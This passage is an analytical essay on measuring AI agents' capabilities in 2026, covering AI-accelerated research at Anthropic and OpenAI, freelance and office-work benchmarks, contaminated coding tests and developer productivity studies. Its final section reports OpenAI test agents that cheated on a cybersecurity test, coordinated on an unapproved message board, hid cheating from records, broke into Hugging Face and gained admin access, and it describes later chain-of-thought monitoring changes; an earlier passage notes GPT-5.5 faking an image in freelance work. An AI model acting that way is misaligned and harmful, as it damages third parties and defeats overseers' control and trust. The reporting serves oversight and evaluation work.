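The low score for serving code is a little surprising, because code can be tested automatically. Automatic checks alone, then, don't make a task easy for an agent. Serving code also has to fit a large private system, and a model may have seen little like it in training. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

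OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth using. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. For each researcher, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In a poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model.

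All these figures are self-reported, and the people in the poll work for the company that makes the agents. Heavy use also doesn't prove that the work is good, because an agent that runs all night and produces nothing adds as much to the total as one that fixes a serious fault.

### Why Naam arrives at 16 minutes

Naam estimates that agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks up to about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. Google's data, which the company published with its model Gemini 4 Argon, covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

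Naam compares these times with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly nine and six hours. METR didn't measure either horizon. Naam estimates them with a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 80% horizon METR did measure for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours and 6 minutes, is only about 12 times Naam's time for OpenAI.

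Part of the gap arises because METR's times come mostly from skilled people who are new to a project. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would reduce his gaps to about 3.3 and 4.1. He attributes much of the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored benchmarks tend to leave out.

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would close a gap of that size in six or seven months. Naam's more serious claim is that real work doesn't follow METR's trend. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than one would expect from the benchmarks.

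We can roughly check this by applying METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates. We use the midpoint of each group of tasks, about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, as its typical length. In October, success fell from 46% to 35% as task length doubled, which gives a β of about 0.46, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives a β of about 0.69 and horizons of about 51 minutes and 13 minutes.

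The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. These figures are rough, because each curve is based on two points and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in either group. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure and this calculation makes no adjustment. But the difference in growth is large, and both growth figures come from the same agents doing the same work.

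A possible reason is that many failures on short tasks have little to do with ability. If a researcher forgets to say which of two files to use, a stronger model may still choose the wrong one. Agents could then get much better at long, difficult jobs without becoming reliable on ten-minute ones.

Naam is therefore right that nobody should read benchmark horizons as the length of job an agent can do unsupervised at OpenAI. His 80% standard suits a manager who wants to hand over a job without checking the result. It is less suitable for judging whether agents speed up research, because a researcher who checks the results can benefit from agents that succeed much less often.

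### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why. According to a summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

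After considering the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that the computing power used to train models had not started to grow faster, so it could not explain the change. Infobae (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

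Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

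METR has other reasons to distrust such answers. In a controlled study of software developers that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI had an effect of only 4% among the 47 newly recruited developers, too small to distinguish from zero, but some developers reported very large gains. METR thinks AI probably did speed up their work, and that the study missed much of the benefit because some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most were missing from it. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

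In September Anthropic published its own measure of automation, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This figure is self-reported too, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised Claude on the work it "led". Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

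### How much the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

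METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's conclusion is more independent than a company's claim, but it still depends on data that Anthropic selected and that nobody else can examine. Anthropic had reason to want a high figure, since rapid progress might attract investors and the company was about to sell shares to the public. It also had reason to want a low one, since its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a warning sign.

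Anthropic's public statements had put the speed-up in its research below METR's estimate of 1.9 times. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In September, in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, without claiming a sustained doubling. A later document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

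These numbers differ by less than the uncertainty in each. The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic had treated a factor of two as significant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

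### Other explanations for the acceleration

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam, who reports their analysis, notes that it does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. A company that hires more researchers, buys more data and runs more experiments should improve its models faster even if its agents contribute nothing.

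This conflicts with METR's account less than it seems to. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but it said other causes unrelated to AI might have made its estimate too high, and it thinks such causes played a large part in late 2025. The two explanations can also overlap. When a company spends more on running agents, an economist may count the money as an input, while METR would count the resulting progress as a contribution from AI. To separate them, someone would have to estimate what the company would have achieved by spending the same money on people or experiments.

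Anthropic may also have been catching up. Todd suggested this before METR's study, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when he examined an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. For example, if the leading companies gain 14 points a year on an index and a slower company goes from gaining 10 to gaining 20, the slower company has doubled its own rate but is improving only about 1.4 times as fast as the leaders had been. METR accepts that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

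OpenAI's figures give some support to this explanation. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, and OpenAI's models score higher on its own version, so we can't calculate a speed-up from these numbers. But the pace of progress doesn't appear to have doubled, even though OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily.

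The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. If agents are best at helping with such tasks, the scores could rise faster than the models' usefulness for other work. METR gives this as another reason its estimate might be too high. However, METR also found signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in practical effects.

### How agents that often fail can still save time

Naam's calculation and METR's conclusion can both be correct. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a job that would take a researcher three hours. She spends 15 minutes writing the request and checking the result, and if the agent fails, she does the job herself. On average she spends about 1 hour and 52 minutes (0.25 + 0.54 × 3 hours), so she gets through such jobs 1.6 times as fast, even though the agent is far below Naam's 80% standard.

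How much time the agent saves depends on how quickly she can check its work. If it has only a 25% chance of success and she needs an hour to find out whether it succeeded, she averages 3 hours and 15 minutes and would be faster without it. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The Princeton reliability group found that agents are poor at telling their successes from their failures, which makes this problem worse.

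Human help also raises the success rate. OpenAI reported in its September study that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. An agent that needs a correction in the third hour fails a test of autonomy, but a researcher who spends two minutes correcting it may still save hours of work.

Large speedups on some tasks produce a smaller speedup across a whole company. If agents made 55% of a company's research work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the research overall would go only about twice as fast (1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2). Speeding up the 55% further would barely help, because almost all the remaining time would go on work that agents can't do. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

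AI is probably speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is much less certain. METR's best estimate is a doubling, but that estimate relies on evidence the public can't see and applies to one company's progress on well-specified tasks. Critics who think language models are too unreliable to matter for AI research are probably wrong, because researchers can benefit from unreliable help. Naam's figures are still good evidence that agents can't yet run the research without people.

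### Research that agents do alone

Two tests give more direct evidence on that claim. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The original authors reviewed the papers the agents wrote and rejected both.

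The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them because of results from low-quality or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. Still, the logs show poor research judgement, whatever the reviewers' taste.

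METR based the other test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of a person's work, worth roughly $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

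Timing a training run shows whether a change to the training method works, so a lack of automatic checks doesn't explain these small gains. The agents started from the contest's 78th record, a program that people had already optimised heavily, so further gains were hard to find. Even experienced contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Both tests used older models than OpenAI and Anthropic had in October, and those newer models might do better.

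OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Those who worked on pretraining, the initial training on text, credited people with every idea for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, and that another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are a few employees' recollections, but they suggest that agents have begun to help choose what to try as well as carry it out. One researcher still considered people better at generating ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

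## Paid work: freelance projects, professional tasks and software teams

Researchers at AI companies know their agents well and can correct them halfway through a job, but someone who hires a freelancer to edit a video usually sends instructions and expects usable files back. A model that could replace the freelancer would do paid work without expert help, which is close to what OpenAI's charter requires of general AI.

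Tests of how well models do paid work give very different results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test in April 2026 and 6.3% on another in July. Critics and enthusiasts can each cite the score that suits them, so it matters what each test measures.

### Freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real projects, most of them from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They paid freelancers an average of $41 for the client's instructions, input files and finished work from a past project. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, though half had taken 11.5 hours or less. One client supplied photographs and wanted a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features.

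An agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer and works alone. Three human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent passes if a majority consider its work at least as good. Its automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

No actual client takes part, and a real client might accept slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price, which the judges would count as a failure. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly everything failed, and two judges who each approved a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). It is more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every piece of work the judges had accepted.

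In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, passed six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those six would have earned it $1,720 of the $143,991 total. GPT-5 passed 1.7%. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. Agents did better at separating vocals from a recording, designing logos and writing code for interactive charts.

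The set-up was part of the problem. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the researchers extended the time and installed more programs.

The best automation rate then rose sixfold in about nine months. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a negligible difference.

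Better models account for only part of the sixfold rise. By July an agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the money ran out. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 (150/0.158), more than the average freelancer's fee. The true cost was lower because most projects finished below the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the one result in six that was good enough.

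That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents are bad at operating professional software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress between rounds of human judging.

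The July results also limit what we can infer from METR's time horizons. METR's curve relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, but on the freelance projects, success did not fall with the length of the job. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a professional does quickly.

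The projects are not a fair sample of all remote work either. The researchers left out back-end programming because judges couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. Models are good at programming, so this probably lowers their scores. The researchers also left out tutoring and project management, which require talking to clients or colleagues, and this may well raise the scores.

### Professional documents and simulated offices

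OpenAI's test GDPval covers much of the office work that the Remote Labor Index leaves out. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take professionals about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a prospective client, using a price spreadsheet and international standards found online. Experts compare the model's document with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie.

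At the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By December, OpenAI was claiming that GPT-5.2 beat or tied with professionals 70.9% of the time, with about 50% wins and 21% ties (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*). GPT-5.5 followed in April with 84.9%, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

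GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. The model doesn't have to ask a manager what the client meant or work out which of three spreadsheets is current, because the task description and attachments contain the necessary background or the model can find it online. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks require a forecast of a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

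GDPval-AA, which the firm Artificial Analysis runs, is sometimes confused with GDPval because of its name. Its scores resemble chess ratings, in that they rank models against one another but don't show how any of them compares with a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 on the test's second version, against 1,735 for Fable 5.1, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*.

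On 2 November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, published GDPx to replace GDPval. Its tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, trading, finance, law and software, and can last up to eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent must find the relevant facts among roughly 2,000 files, as a junior employee would.

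Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on a test of AI agents, with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance. The test weights its 11 fields equally, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged 14.7% on the other nine (12 × 11/9). Its zeros in law and finance therefore explain only a little of its low total.

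The zero in law also doesn't show that models are useless to lawyers. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields are scored pass-or-fail while others give partial credit. If law is a pass-or-fail field, a memo with one serious omission scores the same as a blank page. *APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor, tests work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best of eight agents scored 24% across the three professions in January. The tasks take experts only about two hours, though they also come with many irrelevant files.

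Another weakness of GDPx is that its tasks come from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These firms gain when a test exposes failures that more data might fix, so they have a reason to write tasks that models fail. If they have also sold similar tasks to AI companies, some scores could be too high because models may have trained on those tasks. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks at the first attempt.

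SemiAnalysis says safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits). Without those three fields, Astra would have come first. Carbon led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to its looser filters. A company choosing a product can reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but someone judging what a model could do for an attacker should not, because the model may still have the ability that the filter hides.

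### Why the scores differ so much

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Real freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Office tasks that experts devised | Long assignments in simulated workplaces |
| Time | 29 hours for an average freelancer | 7 hours for an average professional | Up to 8 hours for the agent |
| Background information | Comes with the task | Comes with the task or from the web | The agent may have to search thousands of files |
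| Success | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client | An expert prefers it or calls a tie | Pass-or-fail or partial credit, depending on the field |
| Leading score | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 12% (Opus 5.5, November 2026) |

GPT-5.5's two scores probably differ mostly because the tests involve different kinds of work. Both tests supply the background information and compare the result with a person's, but most GDPval tasks call for research and writing, while most freelance projects call for images, sound or 3D models. GDPx mostly requires text, numbers and code, which suit language models better, but the agent has to find the background information itself.

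The definition of success can change a score just as much. Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% on Agents' Last Exam counts only the tasks it passed outright. Snorkel AI scores the same run at 77.4% on a second measure, which appears to include partial credit. Suppose a contract must meet 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one. It will meet 95% of them on average, but only 36% of its contracts will meet all 20 (0.95^20). That might be good enough for a lawyer who plans to revise the draft, but a client who plans to sign it as written needs all 20 requirements met.

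Test designers also choose how hard to make the tasks. APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham doubt that anyone knows how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work. A score of 24% on such tasks doesn't mean that models can do 24% of a lawyer's work, and a perfect score on GDPval wouldn't mean that they could do all of it. Brand and Burnham would expect models with a perfect GDPval score to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

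Critics are therefore right that high marks on well-specified documents overstate how much of a whole job a model can take over. Models still usually fail when given a complete freelance project or an eight-hour assignment. But the Remote Labor Index doesn't support the view that models have stopped improving at such work, even after allowing for the better set-up.

### Faulty and familiar test questions

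SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real programming problems. For each problem, a model gets the code of an existing project and a description of a fault to repair, and a program then runs tests on the repair. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score about 84%, only slightly more than the best models were already getting.

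OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Unlike the faulty tests, this exposure can inflate scores. A model that remembers the official fix can match the details that a faulty test requires, while a model that solves the problem itself may fail. Above a certain score, further gains could partly reflect memorization.

Many developers had turned to SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI found flaws in that benchmark too. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on it, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Buntz (2026) attaches a warning about memorisation to these scores in *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*.

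Companies rarely publish their training data, so it is difficult to measure how much contamination raises a score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to measure this without access to the training data. They searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, the search results contained both the correct answer and a large part of the question's wording.

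They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to refer to key people or ideas only indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o lost nothing. GPT-4o may have relied less on memory, or it may just have been best at interpreting its own wording. Indirect wording may also make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original, so it isn't certain that contamination caused the whole seven-point drop.

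Their largest figure, that the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions, is the most doubtful. They hid either a word in each question or one of its wrong answers, and asked the models to restore it. But a model that is good at predicting text can often guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence it has never seen. DeepSeek-R1 also got only 29.2% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The results make some contamination very likely but don't give a reliable estimate of how much there was, and they concern models much older than those of late 2026.

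Even a sound test that a model has never seen can fail to measure what software teams care about. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a note whose title says that projects would reject many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. A change can work and still be hard for the next programmer to understand. Snorkel AI's stricter benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, requires the correctness and taste of a senior engineer. Four leading models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, share first place with 34.7%.

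### Whether developers work faster

A model may help people more or less than its scores on tasks it does alone suggest. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) therefore argue that evaluators should measure how far a system changes a person's ability to reach a goal. They support this with 28 examples in which good test results did not lead to useful products. The examples can't show how common such failures are, and some have little to do with language models, such as a hospital system for predicting sepsis that missed 67% of sepsis cases.

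METR made this kind of measurement in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks typically took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

This result is a strong reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much AI helps them. It doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general, because these programmers were using models from early 2025 and already knew their projects thoroughly, so they had less to gain than a newcomer.

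METR's follow-up study, which found an effect of only 4% among new recruits, shows how quickly such a trial can go out of date. In February 2026 METR called its method unreliable because some developers were withholding tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and not affect the rest. AI would save three hours out of 20, but if the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

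Timing each task separately can also make work look slower than it is when a programmer runs several agents at once. Two tasks might take two hours each, or four hours in total, if the programmer does them one after the other. With agents working on both at the same time, both might be finished after three hours. Each task's recorded time would then rise from two hours to three, although the programmer has saved an hour overall.

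Studies of larger groups count what developers produce instead of timing single tasks. A study of 802 developers by He and co-authors found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, were 2.09 times the baseline. The figure suggests a large effect, but a pull request can be anything from a corrected comma to a new feature. If agents encourage developers to submit smaller changes, the number can double without any more work getting done, and someone still has to review each one.

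In results that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, so most of the extra activity had not led to products that more people wanted.

### Whether organisations are slow to adapt

In response to these figures, people who think highly of the models argue that companies organized their work around the speed at which people write code and need time to reorganize it. Low output today may therefore result more from how companies work than from the models' limits.

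Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures, a 180% rise in activity and a 30% rise in releases, are compatible with this. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and planning, review, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, releases come 1.3 times as often (1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8)), which matches the figures. The 36% is chosen to fit, and activity is not the same as speed, but the calculation shows that releases could rise only modestly even with a capable model.

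If the reply is right, output should keep rising for a while even at companies that keep using the same model, as they learn to review and approve work faster. Nobody can confirm that from a single set of figures. The flat downloads are also harder to explain this way, because reorganising a company's reviews doesn't give its customers more time to try new programs. Some of the additional software may also have little value.

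Freelancers and their clients already seem to be adapting. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but it suggests that clients may now be designing different jobs from those in the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether agents can do work designed for people.

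Slow adaptation by companies can't explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index or GDPx, because no company's processes affected the results. The agent had the files, the tools and many hours, and its work still usually fell short. The critics' claim about ability therefore still holds for most of the whole jobs tested. Low output in software is weaker evidence for their claim, since it may reflect slow reviews as much as poor code.

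The distinction also matters for judging danger. A large company may need years to change how it approves software, but a criminal working alone has no approval process and could benefit from a better model on the day it comes out.

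## The Hugging Face attack and what models can do in cybersecurity

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that didn't require attacking Hugging Face, and no criminal was directing them. If models like these can already do this, critics can't dismiss the danger by pointing out that general AI is still some way off.

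### What the agents were supposed to do

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most ran on a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards it puts on its public products.

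Some of the 898 tasks may have no solution, and before July no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so the trouble came mostly from agents that were stuck.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents helped each other cheat through a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cheating, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

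Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and investigated the incident with two METR staff members. In the full report, which has the same title, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and took no payment. But OpenAI limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour, almost all of it from that one week. They did not check how far the agents got into anyone's systems, so we depend mainly on OpenAI for that. OpenAI says outside security advisers helped to validate its findings.

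### What the agents reached, and why they did it

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company. From 13 to 19 July they returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

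GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Agents running on Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Most of the agents had already got the hidden answer to their task by cheating. But some had read online that the scoring program also checked whether an agent had used the intended weakness, and they told the others that an answer alone might fail. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could not have raised their scores by attacking the company, which they did for days.

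Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt likewise found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many looked for ways to hide their cheating from the test's records. Both accounts are somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but Hugging Face still suffered an intrusion into its servers.

One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and stopped, but it resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Others called the activity unethical and left. About 500 of the agents on the board never joined the attack, though not necessarily all for ethical reasons. Safety training evidently had some effect, but it did not stop 700 agents from carrying out the attack.

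### How OpenAI found out and what it changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team repaired it and let testing resume. The people in charge of the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

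Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July the company connected its agents to the attack. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

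OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now requires automatic monitoring of the model's chain of thought whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop and report when a task is broken or impossible. The company paused some training while it made these changes.

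OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI refined the monitoring using this incident, so it might do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour.

### The UK's simulated attacks

We can't infer from one incident how often models succeed at such attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates this by having models attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company, starting after the attacker has gained a foothold. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete all 32 steps.

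| Date of report | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
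| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every run that finished |

Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of completing each run, the newer one would still complete at least three more runs than the older one about one time in eight. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the rise from no completions by any model to several.

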